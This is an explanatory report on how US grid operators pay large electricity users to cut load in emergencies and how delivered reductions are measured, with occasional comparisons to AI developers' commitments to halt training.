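# Do large flexible loads switch off in grid emergencies? The evidence, and what it suggests about AI developers' commitments to stop

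## How large electricity users are paid to switch off

Demand response means paying electricity users to use less when power is scarce or expensive. A steelworks, cold store, bitcoin mine or data center agrees to cut part of its load on request. In return it gets cheaper power, a yearly fee or, in some newer schemes, an earlier connection to the grid. American utilities have made such deals with industry for decades, and the deals matter more now because demand is growing faster than new power plants can open.

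### Shortages and the three alert levels

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators must put in as much power as users take out at every instant. The grid's frequency, which in North America should be 60 cycles per second, shows whether the two are in balance. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops. Small dips happen all day, and operators correct them by increasing the output of power plants. A deep drop is dangerous because protective equipment disconnects generators when the frequency falls too far, which removes more supply and lowers the frequency further. If this continues, the whole grid loses power, and restarting it can take days or longer.

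An operator that cannot add supply therefore has to reduce demand. The crude way is load shedding, in which the operator orders utilities to disconnect ordinary customers, usually a group of neighborhoods at a time. During a freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered up to 20,000 megawatts (MW) of load shedding. One megawatt is roughly what 800 American homes use on average. More than four million people lost power, some for days, and the state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

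North American grid operators share a three-step scale for shortages, the Energy Emergency Alert (EEA). Entergy's *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022), a utility's guide to emergency steps in the central United States, describes each level. At EEA 1, every available power plant is running or has orders to start, but the operator has not yet used its reserves. At EEA 2, the operator draws on those reserves, calls on its demand response programs, buys emergency power, asks the public to save electricity and prepares for load shedding. At EEA 3, rolling outages begin.

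The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), an emergency order from a July heat wave, quotes the reliability standard that defines the alert levels. Only a reliability coordinator, the body with the widest view of a region's grid, can declare an alert, and it may go straight to whatever level it thinks necessary. The standard also requires an operator to bring every available generator online and use its demand response agreements before it asks for EEA 3. Flexible loads are one of the last things an operator can try before it cuts off the public.

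On August 11, 2025, PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic, went through the steps on a small scale in Baltimore because of a failed substation rather than a regional shortage. The equipment failed before dawn. At 10 a.m. PJM called on customers who could cut their use within 30 or 60 minutes, and at 10:45 on those who needed two hours. It called on its emergency resources at 2:15 p.m., lowered the voltage by 5 percent at 3 p.m., and ordered load shedding at 3:52 p.m. About 20 MW of load lost power for 28 minutes, where up to 1,200 MW had been at risk (PJM, 2026). According to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), demand response supplied 230 MW of relief that day.

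### Who does what

The grid operator runs the system minute by minute and, in much of the country, also runs the markets in which companies trade power. PJM does this for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, ERCOT for most of Texas, and MISO for a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana. The utility owns the local wires and usually the meters, and it disconnects customers when the operator orders load shedding. An aggregator signs up many users and sells their combined reduction in demand. PJM calls aggregators "curtailment service providers."

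A market monitor watches for abuse and for rules that work badly. PJM's monitor is a company called Monitoring Analytics. Its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes the company as independent of the market's participants and of PJM's management and board, and as accountable to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC regulates wholesale power sales between states, so it approves PJM's rules and hears complaints about them. ERCOT's grid lies inside Texas, so ERCOT answers mostly to that state's utility commission.

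The Department of Energy normally stays out of grid operations, but in an emergency its secretary can order generators to run. During the 2026 heat wave, the department authorized PJM to turn on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort before EEA 3, with exceptions for places such as hospitals and 911 call centers. PJM told the department that it very nearly had to use this authority on the evening of July 2.

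### What the user gets, and who pays

The simplest arrangement is an interruptible tariff. The utility charges an industrial customer a lower rate all year, and in exchange may order it to cut its power use for a limited number of hours. Other customers cover the discount through their own rates, which is usually justified on the grounds that it costs them less than a power plant built to run for a few dozen hours a year. In MISO, many interruptible customers also count toward the region's required reserves. FERC staff describe these "load-modifying resources" as obligated to curtail in emergencies.

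PJM holds an auction for capacity, meaning the ability to deliver power when needed in a future year, in which promises to consume less compete against power plants. Electricity suppliers cover the cost in proportion to their customers' demand at peak times and pass it on to those customers, including factories that sell PJM their promises to cut. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the price at $28.92 per MW per day for the year that began in June 2024 and at $329.17 for the year that began in June 2026. Utility Dive reports an estimate by Peter Cavan of Unison Energy that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer will rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

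Texas has no capacity market. Instead, ERCOT pays generators and large users for reserves, which are increases in output or cuts in use available at short notice. The companies that supply the state's customers share the cost. For one product, Responsive Reserve Service, a relay disconnects the user when the grid's frequency falls below a set level, so nobody at the plant has to decide to switch off. Another, the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, accepts users with or without such a relay. ERCOT also contracts in advance for cuts during emergencies through its Emergency Response Service.

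Some users cut back without a contract or an instruction to do so. Texas has long divided much of the cost of its transmission lines among large customers according to how much power they use during the quarter-hour of highest demand in each of June, July, August and September. A plant that correctly predicts those four quarter-hours and shuts down for them can avoid most of the charge for the following year, and customers who kept running pay more. This price response helps in an emergency only if the emergency falls on a day when the plant expects a monthly peak.

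The newest arrangement, PJM's "connect and manage" plan, offers users a grid connection but no payment for switching off. According to a summary by the trade group Advanced Energy United, it covers large new users that do not bring their own generation. When PJM faces load shedding, it would cut these users before calling on emergency demand response. A group of state legislators and other parties want PJM to cut them earlier, before it uses any of its paid programs, including the pre-emergency ones. Advanced Energy United reports their argument that if the paid users have to go first, frequent calls will tire them and some will leave the programs.

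### How much there is

FERC staff counted 33,272 MW of demand response in the seven regional wholesale markets in 2024, about 6.5 percent of their combined peak demand. The share varies considerably by region.

| Grid operator | Area | Demand response, 2024 (MW) | Share of peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | Central states, Minnesota to Louisiana | 12,954 | 10.6% |
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | 8,526 | 5.7% |
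| CAISO | Most of California | 4,373 | 9.0% |
| ERCOT | Most of Texas | 4,099 | 4.8% |
| NYISO | New York | 1,921 | 6.1% |
| SPP | Great Plains | 968 | 1.8% |
| ISO-NE | New England | 431 | 1.7% |

Utilities' own retail programs could also supply 30,542 MW by the 2023 count, about 45 percent of it from industry. This total overlaps with the regional market total because a utility can enter its interruptible customers in the regional market, so adding the two would count some capacity twice. In Texas the total grew by 13.5 percent in a year, although the relay-triggered reserves shrank by 279 MW. ERCOT, which commissioned Nicholson, Russo and Bhatt's *Assessment of load participation and demand response in ERCOT* (2026), intends to promote demand response further, including among households.

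Most participants are small. The *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) lists 8,821 MW at 20,883 locations in PJM's emergency programs, or about 0.4 MW per location. But in the territory of one Kentucky power cooperative, 21 sites account for 350 MW.

PJM has come to rely on these users. Its auction for the year starting in June 2028 ended 6,831 MW short of the region's reliability requirement, even after counting 7,017 MW of promised demand response. Without those promises, the shortfall would have been about twice as large.

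All of these figures count what users have promised to cut. Data from July 2, 2026 give some evidence of what they do when the grid is strained. PJM's demand peaked at 162,713 MW just before 6 p.m. that day. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives a preliminary "unrestricted" peak of 168,158 MW, an all-time record. The unrestricted figure adds back the cuts that PJM believes its calls produced. The difference is about 5,400 MW, more than the output of five large nuclear reactors.

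### One factory's year

A hypothetical metals plant in Ohio draws a steady 100 MW. Within two hours, it can drop to 20 MW, enough to keep the furnaces warm and the pumps and lights on. That 20 MW is its firm service level, and the other 80 MW is its committed reduction.

The plant signs with an aggregator, which registers the site and sells the 80 MW in PJM's auction for the year from June 2026 to May 2027. Sellers offered 8,020 MW of demand response in that auction, and PJM counted it as 5,531 MW, about 69 percent, partly because it could call on these users only during certain hours of the day. From June 2027 it can call on them at any hour, and the credited share rises to about 92 percent. At 69 percent, the plant's 80 MW counts as 55.2 MW, which earns $6.6 million over the year at $329.17 per MW per day. According to PJM's *Demand Response* (2026), the aggregator and customer divide the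 money by private agreement. If this aggregator keeps a fifth, the plant receives $5.3 million. In the year that began in June 2024, the same 80 MW would have earned less than $1 million before the aggregator took its share.

This is an availability payment, so the plant collects $5.3 million even in a mild year when PJM never asks it to cut its electricity use.

Suppose that on July 1, 2026, PJM issues a load management alert, which tells participants that a call may come the next day. The plant manager moves a delicate batch to the night shift. The times that follow are real and come from PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026). At 11:30 a.m. on July 2, PJM notifies users who need two hours that they must cut their use from 1:30 p.m. The crew runs the furnaces down, and by 1:30 the plant is drawing 20 MW. PJM releases it at 9:30 p.m. An Ohio user able to respond within 30 minutes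 could keep running until 5:15 p.m. that day. On July 3 the notice comes at 11 a.m., and the plant is down again from 1 p.m. to 9 p.m.

PJM had not declared an EEA 2 when those calls went out, and it did not need to. It classes sites as "emergency" only if they cut their draw from the grid by running their own generators under permits that allow this only after an EEA 2 is declared. It classes all other sites as "pre-emergency" and can call on them sooner.

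The plant's meter records its use hour by hour, and the aggregator then sends the readings to PJM, which compares them with the firm service level. According to FERC's *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026), the data must arrive within 60 days of the event, or PJM pays nothing for participation. For the July 2 event, the deadline is August 31. Meeting it is easy for a factory with one good meter but harder for households. The order arose from a complaint by Voltus, an aggregator, and the group Mission:data, who said that utilities were making household readings almost impossible to get in bulk. Voltus had signed up nearly 20,000 homes around Chicago, but the local utility would supply only data with the customers' identities removed.

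The factory promised 80 MW and delivered 80 MW on both days, so its performance is 100 percent and the availability payment continues. If it had ignored the calls, its aggregator would have risked a financial penalty, though PJM classed neither day as a "performance assessment interval," the kind of emergency in which PJM's heaviest penalties apply. Over the two days, the factory cut its electricity use by 1,280 megawatt-hours. If PJM does not call again before the end of May, the year's payment comes to about $4,100 per megawatt-hour cut, many times the usual price of power.

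The plant's position on its two days in July resembles that of an AI developer under a stop commitment, which is a promise or legal obligation to halt the training, release or use of a model if stated conditions arise. A factory that obeys a call and a developer that keeps a stop commitment both give up something valuable when doing so hurts, mostly for the safety of other people. The power industry's record therefore interests people who study stop commitments. Over the years, grid operators have called in thousands of promises to switch off, and they have meter readings that show who kept them. Stop commitments are recent, and there have so far been few occasions to honor one.

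## Compliance: how a delivered reduction is counted

The Ohio plant in the last section could easily prove that it kept its promise, because it was running at its usual level when each call came. Few real cases are as simple, since a factory may be half shut or working overtime when the call comes. Performance is delivered reduction divided by committed reduction. The committed figure comes from a contract, but the delivered figure depends on the starting level used to measure the drop, and people in the industry disagree about which level to use.

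### Three yardsticks

PJM starts from a site's "peak load contribution," which is its share of demand in the hours when the whole grid was busiest, usually one hour on each of five summer days. PJM also uses this number to divide up the cost of capacity. The committed reduction is the peak load contribution minus the firm service level, and the delivered reduction is the peak load contribution minus whatever the meter shows during the call. Leaving aside a small correction for losses on the wires:

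performance = (peak load contribution − metered load) ÷ (peak load contribution − firm service level)

In winter, a weather-adjusted winter peak replaces the summer one. The formula does not include the site's usage just before the call. According to PJM's *Load Management Report 2022/2023* (2023), 99.98 percent of that year's committed megawatts came under this method.

The remaining 0.02 percent came under a "guaranteed load drop." The user promises to use a fixed number of megawatts less than it would have without the call, so somebody has to estimate that baseline.

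PJM's market monitor favors a third method, which it explains in Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026). It keeps the firm service level as the target but measures the drop from the baseline:

performance = (baseline − metered load) ÷ (baseline − firm service level)

The table applies all three to the Ohio plant, which has a peak load contribution of 100 MW and a firm service level of 20 MW.

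| The plant's day | Baseline (MW) | Meter during the call (MW) | PJM's formula | Fixed drop of 80 MW | Market monitor's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, plant obeys | 100 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Closed for a holiday | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% | No cut expected |
| Half the furnaces on, plant obeys | 50 | 20 | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Half the furnaces on, plant ignores the call | 50 | 50 | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
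| Overtime, plant cuts 80 MW | 120 | 40 | 75% | 100% | 80% |

On the holiday, the plant draws 20 MW before, during and after the call, and nobody there does anything in response. PJM's formula counts this as full compliance, while a contract for a fixed drop would count it as a complete failure. The market monitor would exclude the plant from the total, since a site already at its firm service level has no further reduction to offer.

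The fourth row is a harder case for PJM's method, because a manager who ignores the call still scores 62.5 percent if the plant happens to be using 50 MW less than at its peak. The method works better in the last row, where a plant working overtime at 120 MW must cut 100 MW to comply. A promise to cut 80 MW would leave that plant drawing 40 MW.

There is a reasonable case for PJM's method, which relies on a meter reading rather than a baseline, which is an estimate of what the user would otherwise have consumed. PJM also buys capacity well ahead. If a plant with a 100 MW peak guarantees to be at 20 MW in any emergency, PJM can plan to serve 20 MW, and for planning it doesn't matter why the plant is at that level. A user may also help by putting off work it had meant to start, which doesn't show up as a drop at the meter. PJM's *Demand Response Activity* (2023) lists postponing consumption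 as one way to comply.

### Winter Storm Elliott

The difference between these measures grew very large over Christmas 2022. On Friday, December 23, the temperature in PJM's territory fell about as far as it has in any one day on record. PJM had forecast a peak of 126,968 MW, but demand reached 136,010 MW with demand response reductions added back. By the next morning's peak, about 47,000 MW of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023).

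PJM called on its flexible loads twice. At 5:30 p.m. on the 23rd, it told users with 30 minutes' notice to cut their load by 6 p.m., and at 6 p.m. it told those with an hour's notice to do so by 7. At 4:20 the next morning it began calling everyone, including users who need two hours' notice. It released them in stages between 7:30 and 8:30 that evening.

Aggregators had told PJM they could cut 4,336 MW on the first day and 7,400 MW on the second. Utility Dive, citing PJM's review of the storm, reported that they delivered about 1,100 MW and 2,400 MW. Yet PJM's official performance figure for that year's calls is 125 percent.

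PJM's annual load management report gives both counts, and its delivered figures are slightly lower than the earlier review's. It also covers three calls in June 2022, when PJM needed help only in a small area it calls the Marion subzone.

| Call | Committed (MW) | Reduction by PJM's formula (MW) | Performance | Aggregators' forecast (MW) | Reduction from baseline (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
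| June 14 | 94 | 91 | 97% | 103 | 84.5 |
| June 15 | 103 | 89 | 86% | 103 | 91.5 |
| June 16 | 90 | 59 | 66% | 103 | 68.9 |
| December 23 | 4,252 | 5,074 | 119% | 4,376 | 945 |
| December 24 | 7,439 | 9,678 | 130% | 7,323 | 2,158 |

The 125 percent figure is an average of all five days weighted by megawatts, so it almost entirely reflects December. It is correct as a measure of reductions from winter peaks. On December 24, the users that PJM called were 9,678 MW below their winter peaks, well beyond the 7,439 MW they were required to deliver. But they were only 2,158 MW below what they would have used that day anyway. The other 7,500 MW or so was mostly load that was already off.

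The June rows strongly support this explanation. On three working days that month, the two counts were never more than 10 MW apart. On the Friday evening before Christmas and on Christmas Eve, a Saturday, PJM's formula gave about five times as much as the baseline did. The formula was the same in both months, but the users' consumption before the call had changed.

So users who were already idle did earn credit. PJM notes in the same report that customers whose load was low before a call may show little or no energy reduction and still meet their obligation. The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, likewise found "very little incremental reduction" in *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025), because loads had already fallen when PJM called. PJM's tables don't separate sites closed for the holiday from sites merely running below their winter peak, so the holiday's exact share is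 unknown. The baseline column may also miss some real cuts, because it comes from claims for energy payments, which some sites never file.

O'Neill (2023), in *Load Management and PRD Performance*, told PJM's members that the two calculations "measure 2 different things." PJM uses the second to pay for energy and the first to set penalties and bonuses, which is why idle load earned bonuses. For the December calls, PJM allocated $86 million in bonuses to demand response, compared with $1.3 million in penalties for falling short.

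In winter, PJM's demand response users only have to respond between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. After 9 p.m. on December 23, PJM therefore expected no reductions from them and counted every megawatt they cut as surplus. The surplus credited to demand response jumped from 974 MW to 4,953 MW in one hour, though the rules did not require anyone to reduce more.

Loads can still score poorly under a generous formula. PJM has a smaller program, called price responsive demand, for loads that must drop to a set level when the price of power passes a threshold during an emergency. O'Neill put its performance at about 42 percent on the first day and 54 percent on the second.

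The aggregator Voltus (2023) announced that its PJM customers had performed at 116 percent during the storm, and presented the surplus as extra relief to the grid. The release refers to the company's market commitment, which suggests that Voltus used PJM's formula. If so, 116 percent was a little below average, since all of PJM's users together scored 126 percent over the two December days. The percentage does not show how much load Voltus's customers shed when PJM called them. Voltus gave a total of 11.6 gigawatt-hours for the storm, but that covers all of the United States and Canada.

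### What the control room needed

A grid operator deciding whether to call on flexible loads needs to know how far demand will fall. PJM does not require live readings from these loads. It decides how much to call using aggregators' hour-by-hour reports of the cuts they expect to make.

The aggregators' reports in December 2022 were poor. Their forecasts for the two days, 4,376 MW and 7,323 MW, were within 3 percent of their contractual commitments, as one would expect if most of them had sent PJM the number in the contract rather than an estimate for a holiday weekend in a blizzard. PJM then asked them how they had calculated their figures, and more than 95 percent replied. O'Neill (2024) found in *CSP Expected Reduction Reporting Methods (Summary)* that many appeared to make no allowance for weekends and holidays, most made none for the hour of the day, and only some considered whether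 a site was already shut.

On December 24, demand response fell more than 5,000 MW short of the forecast. At 7:30 that morning, PJM warned its transmission companies that it might have to order load shedding. The only milder step it had left was a voltage reduction, which would have cut load by about 1.3 percent, or roughly 1,700 MW. The shortfall in demand response was about three times as large.

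For this purpose, only the drop from the baseline counts. PJM's forecast already accounts for factories closed on holidays, so an operator who subtracts them again will think there is spare capacity where there is none. The 125 percent is more useful to a planner deciding how much capacity to buy for these customers, who should also know how much of it depended on holiday closures.

A percentage calculated with the market monitor's formula can also mislead the control room. In the third row of the Ohio table, the plant scores 100 percent for a 30 MW cut. If most users are already idle and the rest comply, the score is high even though demand barely falls.

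PJM has since told aggregators to forecast zero reduction for a site that is already down and will go no lower. Their forecasts for the next Christmas were much closer to the cuts delivered during the storm, according to O'Neill, but in the summer of 2025 the forecasts again exceeded the cuts. For the record heat of July 2 and 3, 2026, aggregators forecast cuts of 6,113 MW and 5,037 MW, Baker reported. PJM estimated that its calls lowered the July 2 peak by about 5,400 MW, but that estimate came out before the meter data, which were due on September 14.

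An AI developer's commitment to stop has the same ambiguity. If a developer promises to halt training under certain conditions and has no large run under way when they arise, it complies fully without giving anything up. Its compliance is then only weak evidence that it would halt a run it badly wanted to finish.

### Tests and real calls

In most years, PJM hardly needs its flexible loads, so it tests them. Langbein (2026), in *Load Management and Price Responsive Demand Event Performance Proposed Solution*, lists the results by delivery year (June to May) since 2012.

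| Delivery year | Performance in tests | Performance in real calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | 116% | 104% |
| 2013/14 | 129% | 94% |
| 2014/15 | 144% | None |
| 2015/16 | 134% | None |
| 2016/17 | 153% | None |
| 2017/18 | 163% | None |
| 2018/19 | 146% | None |
| 2019/20 | 150% | 78% |
| 2020/21 | 160% | None |
| 2021/22 | 154% | None |
| 2022/23 | 410% | 125% |
| 2023/24 | 122% | None |
| 2024/25 | 103% | None |

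Measured performance was higher in tests than in real calls in all four years that have both, and PJM's earlier report shows the same for 2010/11 and 2011/12. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a site that has answered a mandatory call doesn't have to take the test. The 410 percent comes from sites that PJM had not called that year. They had committed 441 MW, about 5.5 percent of the total, and produced 1,805 MW of reductions.

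Even so, the old test rules made it easy to score well. The aggregator could choose any working weekday in the warmer months and had to give PJM only 48 hours' notice. It could run as many tests as it liked and submit the results of one. If its sites in a zone together reached 75 percent, it could retest just the ones that had failed. A sensible aggregator would pick a day that suited its customers, and under PJM's formula a plant that was down for maintenance that day would count in full.

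Surplus sign-ups also raise the scores in real calls. An aggregator that has promised 10 MW may register 11 MW of customers to be safe, and the extra megawatt counts toward performance. In 2022/23, registrations totaled 10,632 MW against commitments of 7,699 MW, so if every registered site had dropped exactly to its firm service level, performance would have been about 138 percent of the commitment. Compared with that figure, the 125 percent in Elliott is less impressive than it sounds, even by PJM's own method.

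PJM has chosen the test dates itself since the 2023/24 delivery year, and scores fell to 122 percent and then 103 percent. A fall is what one would expect if choosing the date had helped raise scores, though two years of results are limited evidence. The new test lasts two hours and is still fairly easy. Langbein (2025), in *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education*, describes a sample cycle in which the aggregator learns that its zone's test will fall on one of ten days, hears by 10 a.m. the day before that it is tomorrow, and then gets its normal notice on the day. He imagines the aggregator reminding itself to check that the generator starts.

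Real calls last much longer than tests, and a user can tire of cutting its load or decide that it has done enough. Langbein's later presentation gives an invented example in which three sites together promise 6 MW for eight hours. They average 4.3 MW, or 71 percent. But from 1 to 3 p.m. they deliver slightly more than they promised, so they would have passed a two-hour test held then. At 4 p.m. the largest site drops out, and for the last three hours the group delivers less than half of its commitment.

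Performance averaged 67 percent across PJM's six calls in the summer of 2025, compared with 103 percent in the previous year's tests, according to PJM's *Load Management and PRD Event Performance* (2025). Langbein saw no sign of fatigue, since performance was low on every day and at every hour. Penalties may explain part of the gap, because failing a test carried one and failing those six calls did not. The market monitor objects that an aggregator could also use a test result in place of its performance in such calls, so the aggregator's result for the year might not reflect the calls at all.

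### The market monitor's objections

For a single site, PJM's formula and the monitor's both reach 100 percent when the meter reads exactly the firm service level, so full compliance means the same thing under either. They give different partial credit, as the Ohio table shows, and PJM's method of adding up many sites widens the difference.

The monitor illustrates this with two sites, each with a peak load contribution and a baseline of 15 MW and a firm service level of zero. Together they have promised to cut 30 MW. When PJM calls for the reduction, the first site drops to 10 MW and the second rises to 25 MW. PJM credits the first with 5 MW and counts the second as zero instead of minus 10, for a compliance of 5 out of 30, or plus 17 percent. Counting the second site's increase would give minus 17 percent, because total demand rose by 5 MW.

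This happened on a larger scale on Sunday, January 25, 2026, when PJM called on users around Baltimore and Washington and in Virginia during severe cold. PJM's formula put compliance that afternoon at about 100 percent, while the monitor calculated 58 percent. The monitor explained that many sites, such as a shop that closes on Sundays, were already below their firm service levels before the call, so PJM counted them as overperformers and their surplus offset the shortfall at sites that had not complied.

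When the monitor asked aggregators what had gone wrong, it learned that some users had chosen not to comply. Many others seemed unable to cut their load in such cold, which is when PJM is likely to call for reductions. Penalties can persuade managers to comply, but they can't make it safe to leave a building unheated, so the second problem may be more serious.

Monitoring Analytics' *DR Penalties* (2026) proposes stricter rules. Users would have to be at their firm service level in every hour of a call, with no averaging over the day. PJM would calculate a baseline for every site that sends in meter data, whether or not the site claims an energy payment. It would keep negative results and stop sites in one part of its territory from making up for sites in another. The two sites in the monitor's example would then be scored separately, at plus 33 percent and minus 67 percent.

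PJM defends pooling as a way to spread risk, since one customer's extra cut can make up for another's equipment failure. This is a fair argument for real cuts, because a megawatt saved at one plant usually helps the grid as much as a megawatt saved at another. It is much weaker when the surplus comes from a plant that was already closed. The monitor's proposal would end both kinds of pooling. It seems possible to forbid only the second kind by measuring cuts from a baseline while still letting aggregators combine their customers. Local shortages are a separate problem, because a cut in Chicago does little for Baltimore.

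None of this has changed the formula. FERC approved new penalties for missed calls to reduce load in June 2026, and PJM will calculate them the same way.

### MISO's call on January 24, 2026

The day before PJM's Sunday call, the same winter storm, Fern, also pushed MISO into an emergency. RTO Insider (2026) reported that MISO blamed poor generator performance. MISO called on its load-modifying resources and appealed to the public to save power. MISO (2026) told Missouri's regulators that it had scheduled 2.0 GW of these resources during the storm. Because this is a scheduled amount and not a metered one, it would be unwise, given PJM's experience, to assume that demand fell by that much.

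Hoosier Energy (2026), which supplies member cooperatives in Indiana, reported a delivered figure for its part of the region. It had started its program in June 2023, partly because of Elliott, and this was the program's first call. Word came shortly after 5 a.m. on a Saturday. Participants received official notice about half an hour later and were to reduce their load for four hours from 7 a.m.

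Several of them were already offline or below their threshold. The remaining 11 participants together cut about 20 to 25 MW. Many had practiced in a test the previous fall and knew what to turn off. Hoosier Energy was pleased with the result, and according to its evidence, the users who had load to cut did cut it. Its published figure is also useful because it counts only load that came off the grid and excludes idle sites. But in this early call on a winter weekend, part of the contracted load was again already switched off.

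### Reductions that did not exist

For two and a half years before that morning, Hoosier Energy had been paying participants without asking them to do anything. The payments are for standing ready to cut load, but a dishonest seller can collect them without being ready as long as nobody asks it to cut.

In MISO, a company named Ketchup Caddy copied customer data from a website of the utility Ameren and used it to enroll customers as demand response. According to Utility Dive, about 210 MW of this cleared MISO's 2019 capacity auction, followed by 303 MW and 372 MW in the next two. MISO kept paying the company until October 2021, when it removed the company from its market. Federal investigators took up the case after MISO passed on an anonymous tip, according to FERC's order. Meter readings had not revealed the scheme. FERC ordered Ketchup Caddy to pay $25 million and its owner, Philip Mango,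 to pay $1.5 million and return $506,502 in profits.

Voltus settled a similar case. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), investigators allege that the company's former chief executive, Gregg Dixon, caused it to register users in MISO without their knowledge or consent. FERC said that Dixon had told employees to collect customer data from an Ameren Illinois website. Utility Dive reported that Voltus agreed to pay a $10.9 million penalty and return $7.1 million, and that Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. The case concerned MISO and has no direct bearing on what Voltus's customers did in PJM during Elliott, but it is a reason to prefer meter data to a press release.

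Providers probably overstate their reductions more often than they invent customers. A legal note on Mondaq describes settlements with two other providers, Leapfrog and OhmConnect, as a sign that FERC takes seriously what such companies tell the market about their ability to curtail. In these cases the customers may be real but the megawatts too high, which is harder to spot than a made-up customer list.

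In April 2026 FERC also imposed a civil penalty over what it describes as a scheme that collected millions of dollars in capacity payments from PJM and MISO for an energy efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. Efficiency projects earn capacity payments for lowering demand permanently, for instance with better lighting, so they are not called on to cut power in an emergency and a meter would not show a drop at any particular moment. During Elliott, PJM took their performance from reports it had approved before the year began, and credited them with a surplus of 1,720.9 MW in every five-minute interval of the emergency.

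## Payments and penalties: what makes switching off worthwhile

Most flexible loads are working businesses with real megawatts to cut, and when a call comes, somebody there has to decide whether to obey it. The contract obliges them to, but a plant manager with a half-finished order also knows roughly what stopping will cost. If money is all that counts, the manager should switch off when:

price of power saved + payment for reducing + penalty avoided > value of running

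Each item is in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). The value of running is what the user loses by stopping. For a factory, that is mostly the profit on goods it doesn't make, plus the cost of scrapping a batch or reheating a furnace.

### The choice in the hour of a call

Large loads usually save little on power by switching off. According to S&P Global, the day-ahead price at PJM's western trading hub reached $479.27 per MWh for July 2, 2026, a summer record. But a factory paying a fixed rate of $80 per MWh would save only $80 for each MWh it didn't use.

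The payment for reducing is much larger. During a call, PJM pays for each megawatt-hour (MWh) cut below the baseline, at a "strike price" attached to the site's registration. Langbein, who manages PJM's capacity market operations, uses a strike price of $1,425 per MWh for users on short notice. He puts the penalty for ignoring a call in the worst emergencies, the performance assessment intervals, at about $2,300 per MWh for the year that starts in June 2027. A new penalty for lesser calls, starting in June 2028, is half that rate.

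Suppose the Ohio plant from earlier sections pays $80 for power and receives the full $1,425. The penalty that applies then determines how much running must be worth before the plant should stay on.

| Kind of call | Power saved | Payment for reducing | Penalty avoided | Switch off if running is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call, until May 2028 | $80 | $1,425 | $0 | $1,505 |
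| Ordinary call, from June 2028 | $80 | $1,425 | $1,150 | $2,655 |
| Performance assessment interval | $80 | $1,425 | $2,300 | $3,805 |

Suppose stopping costs this plant $2,000 per MWh. On July 2, 2026, PJM called for the plant's 80 MW for eight hours, or 640 MWh. By complying, the plant would collect or save about $963,000 but lose $1.28 million of business, leaving it about $317,000 worse off. Under the 2028 rules, ignoring the same call would also cost $736,000 in penalties, so the plant would do better to shut its furnaces down.

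These sums treat the plant and its aggregator as one business, as PJM's estimates do. In practice, the aggregator takes a share of the payment, and PJM charges the penalty to the aggregator, which may or may not pass it on. If the Ohio plant's aggregator keeps a fifth of the $1,425 and passes on no penalty, the plant gains from switching off only if running is worth less than $1,220 per MWh, regardless of PJM's rules. Payment is also slow. PJM paid for cuts made in June 2025 on the September bill, and Langbein wants a shorter wait between the event and the reward or penalty.

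The inequality does not include the availability payment, $5.3 million for the Ohio plant, because the payment doesn't affect the plant's choice on July 2. Apart from any penalty, the plant collects the same amount whether or not it switches off.

The yearly payment matters when a company decides whether to sign up. Langbein divides it by the number of hours a user might have to stay off. At a capacity price of $250 per MW per day, one committed megawatt earns $83,950 a year, which is $16,790 per MWh if PJM calls for five hours in the year, $2,798 if it calls for 30 and $840 if it calls for 100. Once the company has signed, these averages are of no use to the shift manager, who only has to decide whether to use the next megawatt-hour.

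A company can also cut its capacity bill without a contract by using less electricity on the few summer days that set its share of the cost. Because it has to guess which days those will be, Langbein estimates that it would need to cut back on about ten days, for three hours each. At the same $250 price, he values those 30 hours at $1,399 to $2,519 per MWh, depending on how much of the bill the company avoids.

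### Six calls without a penalty

Until the spring of 2024, PJM automatically opened a performance assessment interval whenever it called on demand response, so a user who ignored the call put its aggregator at risk of the full penalty. PJM changed the trigger for the delivery year that began in June 2024, and it can now call on flexible loads without opening an interval. It describes users in such calls as required to curtail but not subject to any financial penalty. Langbein estimates that the change cut the incentive to curtail by about 62 percent, from $3,725 per MWh to $1,425.

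He also contrasts flexible loads with power plants. A plant that breaks down during one of these calls sells nothing while prices are high, may have to buy replacement power, and gets credit for less capacity in later years. A flexible load that ignores the call carries on with its main business and gives up only the energy payment.

PJM made no calls in the first year under the new rule, then six in the summer of 2025. This is about as close as the industry has come to a natural experiment on penalties, because the commitment stayed the same while the penalty for breaking it fell to zero. The table shows PJM's scores, from Langbein (2025), *Load Management Event Performance (Summer 2025) and Associated Next Steps*, alongside the market monitor's, from Monitoring Analytics' *DR Nonperformance Penalties* (2026).

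| Call in 2025 | Where | Average length (hours) | Committed (MW) | Delivered (MW) | Performance | Market monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 23 | Mid-Atlantic and Virginia | 7 | 1,387 | 876 | 63% | 69% |
| June 24 | All of PJM | 7 | 4,053 | 2,936 | 72% | 71% |
| June 25 | Mid-Atlantic, Virginia and part of Appalachia | 4 | 1,687 | 1,041 | 62% | 69% |
| July 28 | Baltimore, Washington and Virginia | 5 | 571 | 386 | 68% | 72% |
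| July 29 | All of PJM | 6 | 4,038 | 2,607 | 65% | 70% |
| August 11 | Baltimore | 10 | 226 | 120 | 53% | 49% |
| All six | | | 11,962 | 7,966 | 67% | 69% |

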